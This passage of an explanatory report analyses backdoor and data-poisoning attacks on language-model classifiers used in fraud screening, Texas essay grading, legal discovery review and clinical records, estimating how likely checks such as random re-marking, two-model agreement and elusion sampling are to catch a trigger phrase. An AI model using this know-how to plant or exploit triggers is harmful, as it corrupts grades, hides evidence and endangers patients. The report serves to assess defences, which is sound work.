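The same paper shows that a fraudster may not need a backdoor. Wang and colleagues found a single passage that made the official, untampered Jev choose "billing" for all 200 support messages they added it to. They developed the passage on a different model, without any feedback from Jev.

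Financial classifiers also have weaknesses of their own. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reversed the financial meaning of 317 sentences and found that FinBERT kept its original label for 90.85 per cent of them. It attributes this to the model's reliance on surrounding words and familiar sentence patterns. A company could exploit that reliance by reporting bad news in phrases normally used for good news.

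### Backdoors in tables of transactions

Researchers have tested backdoors on card fraud detection, but in models that classify tables of numbers rather than text. The attacker poisons rows of the training data, and the trigger is a set of changes to the values in a row. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) used a public dataset of 284,807 card transactions, about 0.2 per cent of them fraudulent, with 30 numerical columns. They attacked four kinds of model, including XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees.

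With 1 per cent of the rows poisoned, the models labelled between 99.86 and 99.98 per cent of triggered transactions "not fraud". This measure counts every triggered row that receives the target label, and nearly all the rows were legitimate to begin with. An untampered model that caught 70 per cent of the fraud and raised no false alarms would label 0.14 per cent of the rows as fraud and the other 99.86 per cent as "not fraud", the same figure as for one of the poisoned models. The result is therefore almost no evidence of whether a thief could get a stolen card past the detector.

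The opposite attack, with "fraud" as the target, is more informative. The trigger made the models flag 99.71 to 99.99 per cent of transactions, almost all of them innocent. The rate for one model, TabNet, dropped to about 86 per cent when the attacker poisoned a tenth of the data.

Even so, this attack should be easy to notice. Poisoning 1 per cent of the rows and labelling them as fraud would raise the share of fraud in the training data from 0.2 to about 1.2 per cent. A bank that knows its usual fraud rate would have reason to investigate the increase.

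Pleiter and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on loan data, imagining an applicant who alters a few details so that the model predicts repayment. Changing a single value achieved success rates near 100 per cent, usually with no more than 3 per cent of the data poisoned. In a less conspicuous version, they set three columns to their most common values, a combination that no clean row contained. A real applicant could copy such a trigger only if the lender takes the relevant details from the application form rather than from, for example, a credit agency.

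The attacks in both studies require access to the victim's training data. The studies show that fraud models can learn backdoors, but they don't test the 2020 scenario, in which the victim downloads a poisoned pre-trained model.

### When the text is only one input

In the ACFE survey, 64 per cent of respondents said their anti-fraud analysis used more than one source of data. In these organisations, the effect of a poisoned text model depends on how they combine their evidence.

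Suppose an insurer scores each claim with two models. One reads the claimant's description, the other examines payments and amounts, and each gives a score from 0 to 1. The insurer combines them as follows:

logit = −3 + 2.5 × text + w × transactions

P(fraud) = 1 / (1 + e^−logit)

The weight w sets how much the transactions count. The insurer sends a claim to an investigator if the probability is at least 0.5. A false claim has a text score of 0.9 until the claimant adds the trigger, which forces the score to 0.

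| w | Transaction score | P(fraud) without trigger | P(fraud) with trigger | Still flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.35 | No |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.18 | No |

In the first two rows, the attacker fully controls the text model but escapes the investigator only when the transactions carry less weight, so controlling the text model does not always mean controlling the decision. The third row is a claim with an invented story and ordinary amounts. The backdoor works there despite the heavier weight on transactions, because the text was the main evidence against the claim.

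Framing an honest customer is harder under this formula. With w at 3 and a transaction score of 0.1, forcing the text score up to 1 gives a probability of only 0.45. With a transaction score of 0.2, the probability is 0.52, just enough to flag the claim.

Some insurers might prefer the simpler rule of investigating whenever either score is high. This rule would catch the false claim with suspicious payments whatever the text model did, but a poisoned text model could send any honest claim to an investigator just by scoring it high.

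## Automated essay grading

Some US states are more open about the programs that grade pupils' writing than insurers and banks, which rarely explain how their fraud detectors work. Texas has published enough detail to test each of its safeguards against a backdoor. Its grading program sets the final score for about seven in ten answers.

### From counted features to language models

For essay grading, Kurita and colleagues cited Zhang (2013), *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, a short paper from ETS, which runs the GRE and TOEFL tests. The paper compared human graders with scoring programs such as ETS's own e-rater. The programs measured features such as subject-verb agreement, spelling and capitalisation, and combined the measurements into a mark. They could not directly assess the quality of an argument and were poor at checking whether a claim was true.

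The paper does not mention pre-trained language models. In 2013, e-rater would probably have counted "brelvic" in a student's essay as a spelling mistake.

Students could already cheat such programs in simpler ways. Zhang describes a 2001 experiment in which an early version of e-rater gave its highest mark to a very long essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times. Human graders gave the same essay the lowest mark. ETS fixed this fault, but Zhang thought students might still gain from using memorised passages and sophisticated words. Duplicated text can also fool a scorer fine-tuned from a newer relative of BERT, so students don't necessarily need a backdoor to cheat.

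The damage from a wrong machine mark depends on how a test uses it. The GRE used e-rater only to check the human grader's mark. If the two marks differed too much, another person graded the essay. Only human marks counted, so a backdoor could not have raised a GRE mark by itself. TOEFL combined human and machine marks, so a backdoor could have shifted the result a little if the gap between them was too small to bring in another grader.

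Zhang considered automated scoring too immature to provide the only score in tests with serious consequences. One of Zhang's conditions for using it this way was quality control that catches faulty scores before they are reported.

### What the Texas engine runs on

Texas tests its pupils with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, or STAAR. A redesign gave the tests six to seven times as many open-ended questions, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, when an automated engine took over much of the scoring.

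The engine comes from Cambium Assessment. *Empowering Educators with Innovative AI-Based Assessment Solutions* (2023), a case study by the trade association SIIA, credits the company with more than 100 million tests in 26 states and jurisdictions.

The most detailed account of the engine is the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, which covers that spring's reading and writing tests. It describes two models that the engine combines for every question, including one called "the classical model", but does not name any pre-trained model.

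Florida also uses Cambium's engine, which combines two models. According to the Florida Department of Education's slides, *Scoring of B.E.S.T. Writing in 2023–2024 and Beyond* (2023), the classical model relies on measures of grammar, spelling and sentence quality, plus a statistical analysis of vocabulary. The other is a language model that uses pieces of words and their order. Cambium fine-tunes it for each essay question. The language model typically outperforms the classical one, and the two together do slightly better than either alone. The engine still marks most of the state's writing tests, according to the department's *2025–26 B.E.S.T. Writing Assessments Fact Sheet* (2025).

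Cambium Assessment announced in 2022 that its live scoring used transformer-based networks, the family that includes BERT. The ASU+GSV Summit's profile of Sue Lottridge, one of Cambium's chief scientists, says that all the company's language software uses large language models. Cambium's researchers also published *Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models* (2021), but the paper doesn't show which model later marked essays in Texas.

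The Texas engine therefore very probably includes a fine-tuned language model, but none of these sources explains where its starting weights came from. The Florida slides mention modelling "a large number of responses", so Cambium may have done some or all of the pre-training itself, on student writing. The 2020 attack could in principle affect the engine only if Cambium started from publicly downloaded weights, as Roblox did for its chat filter.

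### Which answers a person reads

In spring 2024 the engine processed 9,690,388 answers, about two-thirds of them short answers worth one or two points and the rest essays. It first applied fixed rules that gave a zero, without human review, to blank answers, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays that copied at least 80 per cent of their text from the test materials.

The engine could send the remaining answers to a human marker at random, because of a code for unusual content or marks, or because it had low confidence in its own mark. In all three cases, the human mark replaced the engine's. The table gives the share of all answers in per cent.

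| Type of answer | Number | Random sample | Unusual content or marks | Low confidence | All human-marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 6,467,813 | 9.8 | 1.6 | 16.3 | 27.8 |
| Essays | 3,222,575 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 16.5 | 29.2 |
| Both | 9,690,388 | 9.6 | 2.3 | 16.4 | 28.2 |

The other 71.8 per cent kept the engine's mark. Texas used one version of the engine while pupils were taking the test, then retrained it and rescored everything. Each version flagged about a tenth of the answers, so the low-confidence share is well above the intended 10 per cent.

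The agency concluded that every question met its standards for agreement between engine and human markers. Those standards concern typical answers, whose scores a backdoor is designed not to change.

### Each check against a trigger

#### Unknown words

One code sends an answer to a human expert when too much of its vocabulary is missing from the engine's training sample. This is a weak defence against rare triggers, because the engine measures what share of the letters belongs to known words, and a single odd word barely changes that share. In an essay of 300 words and 1,300 letters, "brelvic" would add seven unknown letters, or about 0.5 per cent. Even 30 copies of "cf", the number used in the Enron spam experiment, would make up less than 5 per cent.

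The Texas report doesn't give the threshold. The Florida slides describe the code as covering answers in which most words are unfamiliar. The Texas results fit that description, since human experts gave a score of zero to 97–100 per cent of the answers with this code, so the code seems to catch mainly gibberish. The agency suggested that it might stop sending these answers to people.

A rare word would make up a larger share of a short answer. Adding "brelvic" to a sentence of 50 letters would raise the unknown share to 12 per cent, which is probably still too low. A trigger made of ordinary words, such as "in the fullness of time", would not raise it.

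#### Two models that must roughly agree

Essays have a better safeguard, though Cambium may not have designed it with tampering in mind. Both models separately give each essay a mark from 0 to 3 for ideas and a mark from 0 to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar. The engine adds the two models' marks to imitate two human markers, so the total for ideas runs from 0 to 6.

The engine does the addition with probabilities. If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to each mark, the probability of a total of 2 is

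P(2) = P₁(0)P₂(2) + P₁(1)P₂(1) + P₁(2)P₂(0)

The engine calculates this for every possible total and reports the most probable one. If the two models' own marks differ by more than one point, a human expert reads the essay.

A poisoned download could corrupt the language model but not the classical one, which is not built on a downloaded model. For example, a trigger might force the language model to give an essay 3 for ideas when the two models would otherwise have agreed on the score.

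| Classical model's mark | Total without trigger | Total with trigger | Does an expert read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | No |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | No |

A backdoor that completely controlled the language model would add one point out of six, and only for pupils who already write fairly well. By the same reasoning, it could add at most one point for conventions. Together, these two points out of ten could still lift a pupil into a higher performance level.

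An attacker might do better with a backdoor that adds one point to the model's normal mark, but the attacks of 2020 and 2021 all forced a fixed output. The safeguard would also fail if both models depended on the same poisoned download, because the trigger could affect both in the same way. The example assumes that the Texas engine divides the work as Florida's does, which the phrase "the classical model" suggests but doesn't prove.

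Under the retrained engine, nearly 30,000 essays went to experts with the code for unusual marks, which also covers very short essays with surprisingly high marks. A few dozen essays from an attack would not stand out among them.

Short answers don't have this protection. The engine scores them by combining the two models through logistic regression, which learns each model's weight from human marks. The language model is usually better and may well get more weight. If it does, a poisoned language model that gives an extreme score could override the classical model, though the gain is only one or two points per answer.

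#### Confidence

Another statistical model estimates how likely the engine's mark is to match a human's, and the tenth of answers with the lowest estimates go to a person. This works well for answers that are hard to mark. The engine's total for ideas matched the human total on 33 to 50 per cent of the low-confidence essays, depending on the grade, compared with 49 to 59 per cent of the random sample.

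A backdoor tends to make a model very confident, and in a grader with only one model, that confidence would prevent the essay from being sent to a human marker. The Texas system estimates confidence from the outputs of both its language model and its classical model. A backdoor could make the language model completely confident in one mark while the classical model favours another. Cambium built the estimate from ordinary answers, few of which would produce this combination, so only a test could show how the estimate would respond.

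#### The random sample

Random selection is the one check that a trigger cannot influence. If 50 pupils use a trigger and the state re-marks 10 per cent of essays at random, people will read about five of the 50. The chance that they read none is

0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

In Texas, human markers also scored 9.0 per cent of essays. If 50 pupils used the trigger, a sample of that size would include 4.5 of their essays on average, and the chance of it including none would be 0.9 per cent. Human markers will therefore almost certainly see the trigger, but they have no reason to notice it, because Texas hides the engine's mark from them to keep the two marks independent. They give each essay the mark it deserves, and that mark becomes final, while the 45 or so pupils outside the sample keep their inflated marks.

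Somebody would have to compare the engine's marks with the human marks afterwards and look for what the mismatches had in common. Mismatches are frequent, though. In the random sample of 36,722 seventh-grade essays, the engine's total for ideas differed from the human total by more than one point in 8.2 per cent of cases, or about 3,000 essays. Five more such mismatches would raise that percentage by roughly 0.01 points. Human markers also disagree. Two of them gave the same mark for ideas to only 64.0 per cent of these essays.

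A much larger attack could also stay within the state's limits. Texas treats a question as faulty if the average engine mark and the average human mark differ by more than 0.15 standard deviations. For ideas in seventh grade, that is about 0.29 points, and the engine was already 0.09 points too generous. If a trigger added four points to each essay and no other check intervened, the average would cross the limit once about 5 per cent of the essays contained it:

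(0.29 − 0.09) / 4 = 0.05

With 395,432 seventh-grade essays, that is nearly 20,000 pupils.

A comparison by school would be far more sensitive. The Texas report breaks its results down by sex, ethnicity, economic disadvantage and whether pupils are still learning English, but not by school. If half of the 100 seventh-graders at a school used the trigger, about nine of the school's essays would be in the random sample, and four or five of those would have engine marks that were far too high. Normally fewer than one of the nine would show a large gap in either direction. But if the two-model safeguard limited the gain to one point, even this comparison would show little, because one-point gaps are common.

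Florida's rules allow a weaker alternative, in which people check a set number of the first answers received. According to the slides, this sample is not representative and covers only the early part of the testing period. The check would therefore miss pupils who used a trigger later.

#### Retraining and repeat runs

Texas retrained the engine a few days after testing ended, using human-marked answers from the random sample. The sets had 2,515 to 8,144 essays per question, far fewer than Shen and colleagues needed to weaken most triggers in their experiments.

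The new training data would also contain few counterexamples. The state used 17.4 per cent of the sampled essays for retraining and validation, because the other human marks were not ready in time or were unsuitable. Of 50 essays with a trigger, the expected number in that set is

50 × 0.090 × 0.174 ≈ 0.8

According to Florida's slides, Cambium also runs the validation answers through the engine again after installing it, and every mark, code and confidence value must match the earlier run. This would probably reveal a different model swapped in after validation, since new weights would change at least some of the confidence values. It would not detect a backdoor present before validation, because both runs would use the same poisoned model.

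#### Rescoring on request

Parents and schools can also ask for a human to mark an answer again. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that the district submits the request and the state charges a fee, which it waives if the mark changes. This could help a pupil whose mark a backdoor had lowered, if somebody thought the mark looked wrong, but nobody has a reason to pay for a check on a mark that is too high.

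A backdoor in the engine could not affect the Spanish-language version of the tests at all, because people mark every written answer.

### A poisoned grader of chatbot answers

Kurita and colleagues did not test essay grading. The closest experiment concerns language models that mark the output of other language models, a common way to compare chatbots. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B to give marks from 1 to 5 according to a written rubric, and poisoned 10 per cent of the 100,000 training examples. They trained a second model, standing in for a dishonest student, to put the trigger in every answer, then had the poisoned grader mark its answers to 80 questions.

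The researchers varied how much of the training data the attacker controlled. With the least control, the attacker could add a trigger only to answers that already had top marks. With more, the attacker could also change the marks. With full control, which the paper equates with weight poisoning, the attacker could also choose which examples to alter. The table shows the percentage of answers that received the top mark before and after the attack.

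| Attacker's control | Trigger "cf" | Writing style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0 → 1.3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Text and marks | 0 → 25.0 | 13.8 → 85.0 | 0 → 10.0 |
| Text, marks and choice of examples | 0 → 93.8 | 5.0 → 62.5 | 5.0 → 87.5 |

With full control and "cf" as the trigger, the average mark rose from 1.5 to 4.9. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model used as a reference, gave the answers an average mark of 1.6. Poisoning 1 per cent of the training data was enough to give 81.2 per cent of the answers the top mark.

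The other two triggers, a writing style and a sentence structure, seem better suited to an exam because neither a vocabulary check nor a human marker would flag them. But they made the grader worse at scoring ordinary answers. Before the attack, its scores exactly matched GPT-4o-mini's on 42.5 per cent of those answers. With full control, that figure rose slightly to 45.0 per cent for "cf" but fell to 33.8 per cent for the writing style and 25.0 per cent for the sentence structure. A state that compares its engine with human markers before using it would have a good chance of noticing a drop of that size.

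The attacker can also place the trigger in the question or the rubric. The share of answers that got the top mark was 60.0 per cent with "cf" in the question and 67.5 per cent with it in the rubric. This could matter for a grader that reads the rubric every time it marks an essay. In a state test, though, every pupil answers the same question under the same rubric, so all the marks would rise together and the random sample would reveal the attack at once.

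Tong and colleagues also made the grader mark down a competitor's answers. With "cf" and full control, it gave 96.2 per cent of them the lowest mark. The unpoisoned grader had already given that mark to 68.8 per cent, so the attack added only 27.4 percentage points.

The experiment is limited as evidence about schools. A chatbot wrote the 80 answers, most of which were poor, and a single model marked them without a classical model or a human alongside it. The victim also used the poisoned grader without training it further. When the researchers fine-tuned the "cf" version further on clean data, the share of top marks fell from 93.8 to 6.3 per cent. Averaging the "cf" version's weights with those of another poisoned grader reduced the share to zero.

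Cambium fine-tunes its language model for each question, so the first of these results is a reason to doubt that such a backdoor would last in its engine. Unlike RIPPLES and NeuBA, however, Tong and colleagues' backdoor was not designed to survive fine-tuning.

### Who could gain from a trigger

A pupil has an obvious motive but little chance of getting a poisoned model into Cambium's engine. Someone else would have to plant the backdoor and tell the pupil the trigger phrase, and the pupil would have to remember it in the exam.

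A tutoring company could sell such a phrase. Its customers might not know what they were buying, since coaching often includes set phrases for openings and conclusions. Each new customer would increase the company's profit but also its risk of exposure, because more human markers would see the phrase. Anyone who knew the secret could also reveal it.

A school also has a motive if the authorities judge it by its results. A teacher could tell a whole class to begin with the same sentence, and 30 essays with the same opening would look like ordinary exam preparation. However, such a group is the easiest to find by comparing engine and human marks school by school.

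An attacker who wanted to lower certain students' marks would need a phrase those students already use, such as a regional expression. Zhang warned that scoring engines can inherit the biases of the graders whose marks they learn from. An investigator could therefore mistake the lowered marks for ordinary bias, as with comment filters.

All these attackers would struggle to find out whether their trigger worked, whereas spammers can send themselves test messages. Texas releases results only after all testing is complete, and a pupil's report gives the total points for the test, with no separate mark from the language model. An attacker who had planted six triggers without knowing their effects, as in NeuBA, might need several pupils and a full year to learn what each one did.

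Practice tests could shorten the search for a trigger that works. According to the Florida slides, several programmes use automated scoring for interim tests, and SIIA stresses how quickly Cambium returns marks to teachers. If the interim and final tests used language models fine-tuned from the same poisoned pre-trained model, a school could try out triggers on the interim test and use the best one in the final. However, the fine-tuning differs from question to question, so a trigger that earned top marks in the practice test might earn a different mark in the real one.

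## Screening of legal documents and medical records

Texas re-marks about a tenth of its pupils' answers at random, so people will read at least a few answers from any large batch that contains a trigger. Lawyers and medical researchers often have too much text for that. A company facing a lawsuit may hold half a million emails, of which a few thousand matter to the case. A hospital has notes on every patient it has treated, but a researcher may want only the notes on the few hundred with a particular disease. A program picks out the items that look relevant for people to read, and they may never open the rest.

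The most serious error in screening is a missed relevant item. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of relevant items that the program finds. Someone who wanted to hide a document or a case of disease would choose "not relevant" as the backdoor's target label. If the backdoor worked, the program's users would not see the item, so they would have no wrong result to question.

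### Casetext's filter for overruled cases

For legal filtering, Kurita and colleagues cited a 2019 blog post by Casetext, a US company that sold legal research software. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on legal technology, the post says Casetext used "techniques similar to BERT and GPT-2" (GPT-2 was an early OpenAI language model). Casetext's *Humans and AI* contains the same phrase and explains what the techniques were for.

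Casetext's product was a citator, a service that warns lawyers when a later decision has overruled the case they want to cite. Its program scanned every new decision from an appeals court or higher and flagged any passage with even a small chance of overruling an earlier case. Lawyers then read those passages and recorded which cases were no longer good law. The program was trained on several thousand overruling decisions in which lawyers had highlighted the relevant words.

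The new techniques cut the share of passages that Casetext's lawyers had to read from 10 per cent to 3 per cent. This made the citator cheaper to produce, but it meant that no lawyer there checked how the program had classified the other 97 per cent.

Of the five sources in the 2020 list, this one fits the attack best. The phrase "similar to BERT" could mean that Casetext fine-tuned a downloaded model or that it trained its own. A download seems more likely, because the post praises pre-training for making small labelled datasets sufficient, and Casetext had only several thousand examples. Casetext's other software mostly worked differently. Dewey B Strategic's *Bringing Neural Nets to the Law* (2021) reports that all the company's products relied on keywords and citations between cases until it released Parallel Search, which searches for similar meaning. That doesn't quite match the 2019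 account of the citator, unless the statement covered only the search tools that customers used.

Judges write court decisions, so an attacker would struggle to get a made-up trigger word into one. The name of an old case would be a better trigger, because a passage that overrules a case normally names it. The filter would discard that passage, and the old case would never get its warning flag. Court decisions are public, however, and Casetext said its competitors had lawyers read new cases in full, so an opposing lawyer who used a competing citator would probably see the warning. That check could also fail, since Casetext said it had caught overruling passages that its competitors had missed.

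### CoCounsel and the models under it

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, bought Casetext in August 2023 for $650 million. By then, Casetext's key products included CoCounsel, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Thomson Reuters (2023). Customers lost access to the old platform after 31 March 2025, as Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel 2.0 Migration Information* had announced. Ambrogi (2025), in *Descrybe joins group of leading legal research tools in university curriculum*, called Casetext "kaput" and noted that its free search features were also gone.

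Thomson Reuters (2026) describes the current version of CoCounsel, CoCounsel Legal, as an agent built with software from Anthropic. Its Tabular Analysis function lets a lawyer ask up to 100 questions about as many as 10,000 documents and returns the answers in a table. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal — August 2026 Releases* (2026) lists "sifting thousands of discovery documents" as one use of CoCounsel Legal and explains that Tabular Analysis runs by default on Thomson, the company's own language model.

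Thomson Reuters says in its *Thomson technical report* that it built Thomson by further training two models with published weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B. The work took three months and a team of at most three dozen engineers and scientists. The legal software company Harvey similarly built its model Tenet on Kimi K3, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*.

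The warning Kurita and colleagues gave in 2020 therefore applies more clearly to legal software now than it did then. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with Qwen or Kimi, and the country a model comes from is not evidence of tampering. As with Roblox Guard, the experiments on BERT are a poor guide to much larger models, and the larger of the two Qwen models has 397 billion weights.

One outside academic tested Thomson with questions from his corporate tax class, and another evaluated the quality of its citations. The Next Web reports that both were pleased with the answers. These tests measured performance on clean inputs, which a well-made backdoor would leave intact.

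### Document review in litigation

In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each party has to hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. When there are too many documents to read, lawyers can use technology-assisted review. They label some documents as relevant or not relevant, a classifier learns from the labels and ranks the rest by likely relevance, and the lawyers read from the top of the ranking. The classifier then trains on their new labels as well. When relevant documents become rare, the lawyers have to decide whether to stop.

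They commonly make that decision by taking a random sample of the documents they haven't read. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the share of relevant documents in the unread pile. It explains that a sample of 2,399 is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, and remarks on the field's "odd fixation" with that number. The figure comes from a standard formula:

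n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400

The 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence and the 0.02 is the margin of error. The two 0.5s come from assuming that half the pile is relevant, the case that needs the largest sample. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises describing a sample by its margin of error and confidence level, when "a random sample of size 2,400" would be more direct.

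Some lawyers stop only if the sample contains no relevant document at all, a test called "accept on zero". If the test fails, they add the sample to the training data, resume the review and later draw another sample. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that repeating the test introduces a bias, because the process is more likely to end on a sample that happens to look too good. Suppose an inadequate review has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one test and doesn't improve between tests. Its chance of passing at least one of five is

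1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

Another rule in *Heuristic Stopping Rules* ends the review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant one found so far, without sampling the unread documents. If a backdoor hid 20 relevant documents from the lawyers, they would stop 24 documents sooner.

### Twenty documents among half a million

Suppose a company's lawyers have stopped reading and 500,000 documents remain. A backdoor has pushed 20 incriminating emails to the bottom of the ranking, and the rest of the pile really is irrelevant. The lawyers draw a random sample of 2,400. Their chance of seeing at least one of the 20 is

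1 − (1 − 20 / 500,000)^2,400 ≈ 9%

The check would miss all 20 emails about 91 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the lawyers would have to read about 70,000 documents, or 14 per cent of the total.

The sample is much better at detecting ordinary failures. If a weak classifier had left 5,000 relevant documents behind, 1 per cent of the pile, a sample of 2,400 would contain about 24 of them. Lawyers designed the check for errors on that scale. A sample with no relevant documents shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that elusion is below about 0.125 per cent:

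(1 − 0.00125)^2,400 ≈ 5%

In a pile of 500,000, that still allows for about 625 relevant documents.

Recall is no more sensitive, because it counts every relevant document equally, even though the 20 might decide the case. If the lawyers had found 10,000 relevant documents and missed only the 20, recall would be 99.8 per cent, which would look excellent in a report to the court.

The sample would help more if the lawyers happened to draw one of the emails and investigated why the classifier had ranked it so low. They could then search the whole collection for similar messages. But with an accept-on-zero test, they might just add the email to the training data and continue the review. One example labelled "relevant" may not be enough to remove a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning.

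#### Who writes the documents

A party to a lawsuit can easily get a trigger into the text, because its own staff wrote the documents. An employee could add "brelvic" to an email signature and hope that the employer's lawyers never see the messages. The word would have to be there before the dispute, because editing old emails after a lawsuit begins would be tampering with evidence, and the recipients may still have the originals.

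A project's code name would avoid this problem, since the incriminating emails already contain it. But lawyers who know the code name can look for it with an ordinary keyword search, which does not depend on the classifier.

The trigger could also target the other side's software. A company that hands over 500,000 documents would benefit if the opposing lawyers' program ranked the most damaging ones last. The company controls the text of its documents but can't choose the opponent's model, so it would have to poison a model that many law firms use, long before it knew who would sue. That much effort and risk may make sense only for a company that expects many lawsuits.

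A bulk reviewer like Tabular Analysis gives lawyers some protection, because they can verify the model's answers by clicking through to the source document or asking for exact quotations. A document that the model wrongly marks as irrelevant also stays in the table, but a lawyer who filters for relevant documents won't see it.

Kurita and colleagues did not test a legal filter. Their closest experiment was on spam, using Enron emails that resemble the material in a corporate lawsuit. The attack may have been less effective there because spam contains strong signals. An email that matters to a lawsuit may read like any other business email, so a trigger might change its classification more easily, but testing this would require an experiment with relevance labels.

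### Finding cases of disease in 2016

Doctors record some information as codes, such as a standard number for diabetes, and the rest as free text. Codes are easy to search but leave things out. A doctor who only suspects a disease may mention it in the text without entering a code, so researchers who count cases by code alone will miss that patient.

Ford, Carroll and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records*, reviewed 67 studies that searched the free text of records as well as the codes. The studies, published between 2000 and 2015, covered 41 conditions, including obesity, influenza and depression, and most used records from US hospitals. Median sensitivity was 62 per cent with codes alone and 78 per cent with codes and text together.

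Sixteen of the studies (24 per cent) used a keyword search to extract information from the text. Another 45 (67 per cent) used hand-written rules, which could, for instance, recognise that "no sign of pneumonia" doesn't indicate a case. Only six (9 per cent) used machine learning or a mixture of methods. Learning from data was more common in the next step, deciding whether the patient had the disease, where 22 studies used or tested logistic regression or machine learning. Ford and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between rules and machine learning.

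The review therefore only weakly supports the claim that weight poisoning threatens medical filtering. BERT didn't exist yet, and an attacker couldn't poison the pre-trained weights of hand-written rules or methods such as logistic regression and decision trees, because they don't start from any. A stray "cf" in a patient's notes would change nothing unless a rule mentioned it or the training data contained it.

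A missed case also had limited consequences in most of these studies. The most common purpose was to find patients for further research, in 29 of the 67 studies. Twelve monitored epidemics and five recruited patients for clinical trials. Only three aimed to improve treatment decisions, partly because the reviewers excluded papers on developing decision support.

### Clinical language models

Medical researchers have since adopted pre-trained models. According to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, they often reuse shared models to extract information from health records and summarise notes. The paper lists BioBERT, trained on biomedical articles, and GatorTron, trained on clinical records with patients' identities removed.

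Hospitals have a reason to prefer small models that they can run themselves, since patient records are confidential. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) states that medical institutions often fine-tune models like BERT to keep control of their data. But its only citation for this is *BadCLM* (Lyu, Bi and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on a research dataset. Neither paper names a hospital that screens its records this way, so they show that researchers use such models but not how much hospitals rely on them.

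Confidentiality also makes downloaded models harder to replace. Ford and colleagues noted that privacy rules make medical text difficult to obtain for developing and testing programs. A hospital that distrusts a published clinical model may have enough notes to fine-tune another one, but probably not enough to repeat the pre-training.

Some clinical models have several suppliers. Lyu and colleagues describe how ClinicalBERT's makers started from BioBERT, whose makers had started from Google's BERT. A hospital that downloads ClinicalBERT is trusting all three groups. A backdoor planted in the original BERT would have to survive two more rounds of pre-training before the hospital's fine-tuning, so ClinicalBERT's makers could plant a working backdoor most easily.

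### Backdoor experiments on medical text

Lyu and colleagues attacked programs that use a patient's notes from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records. The triggers were the strings "mn" and "cf", which Kurita and colleagues had also used. A model's attention heads determine which words influence each other, and Lyu and colleagues added a term to the training loss that made some of these heads concentrate on the trigger.

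Afane and colleagues chose triggers that would look normal in the text. They imagined a drug company attacking a program that sorts descriptions of symptoms into 22 conditions. The word "fever" made the program choose a diagnosis related to high blood pressure. They also imagined the owner of "TikTalk", an invented social media platform, attacking a mental health classifier. The platform's name made the classifier label people as psychologically healthy instead of recognising social media addiction.

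The table gives the success rates in per cent, with no defence in place. Each range covers the different models tested.

| Experiment | Task | Trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Predict death in hospital | "mn", "cf" | 88 to 91 |
| Afane and colleagues | Choose among 22 conditions | "fever" | 69 to 96 |
| Afane and colleagues | Classify mental health | "TikTalk" | 95 to 100 |

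None of these experiments attacked a system in use at a hospital, and none tested the 2020 scenario. Lyu and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning themselves, so the backdoor didn't have to survive a victim's training. Afane and colleagues poisoned the data by altering 5 to 10 per cent of the victim's training examples.

#### A missing baseline

The success rates for predicting death must be interpreted with care because most patients survive. Only 359 of the 3,107 hospital stays in the test set ended in death, so a program that always predicted survival would be right 88.4 per cent of the time.

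Lyu and colleagues tested both directions on ClinicalBERT. In the first test, the trigger was meant to turn "death" into "alive". It succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time, and the poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary notes was 89.5 per cent. This accuracy implies about 326 errors. If all of them were deaths that the model had failed to predict, it was already labelling

326 / 359 ≈ 91%

of the dying patients as "alive" without any trigger. The true figure may be much lower, but the paper gives no flip rate for an untampered model, so nobody can tell how much the trigger added. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, doesn't settle the matter, because a model can rank patients fairly well and still label almost all of them "alive".

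The second test is much stronger evidence. The trigger changed "alive" to "death" 90.3 per cent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary notes was 89.1 per cent. Even if all of the roughly 339 errors on ordinary notes were false predictions of death, they would amount to only 12 per cent of the 2,748 survivors, so the trigger raised the rate of such predictions by at least 78 percentage points.

Lyu and colleagues worry most about an attacker who delays urgent treatment, which would require making a dying patient look safe. Their results provide weaker evidence for that attack than for the opposite one, which makes a patient who will recover appear to be dying.

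#### Triggers that doctors already use

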